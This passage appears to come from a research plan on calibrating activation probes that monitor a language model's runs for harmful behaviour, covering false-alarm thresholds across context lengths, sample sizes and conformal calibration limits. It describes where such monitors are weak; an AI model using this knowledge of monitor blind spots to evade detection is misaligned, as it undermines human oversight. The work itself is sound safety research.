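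4. **Compare detection at equal false-alarm rates.** For each remedy, adjust the threshold on the test runs until every length has the same false-alarm rate, then measure how many harmful runs it detects. This shows whether the remedy improves the probe's ranking or only moves its threshold.

The baseline should be the raw score with a recalibrated threshold. In a model with a causal mask, later text can't change earlier activations, so one run of 500,000 tokens can provide a test at every shorter length on the same task.

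For a 5% target, 475 benign test runs at each length give a standard error of one percentage point. A 1% target is harder to check because 400 runs give a standard error of half a point, which is half the target. With 1,600 runs, the standard error falls to a quarter of a point.

Testing every remedy on the same harmful runs takes much less data than testing each on a separate sample. Suppose one remedy detects 75% of harmful runs and another 70%, and they disagree on 10% of runs. About 310 harmful runs are enough to find the difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. Separate samples would take about 1,250 harmful runs for each remedy.

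Results between 25 and 99 runs would be especially useful because conformal calibration can't provide a finite threshold for a 1% false-alarm target in that range. A developer then has to rely on standardization and its assumption about the tail, or accept a higher false-alarm rate.
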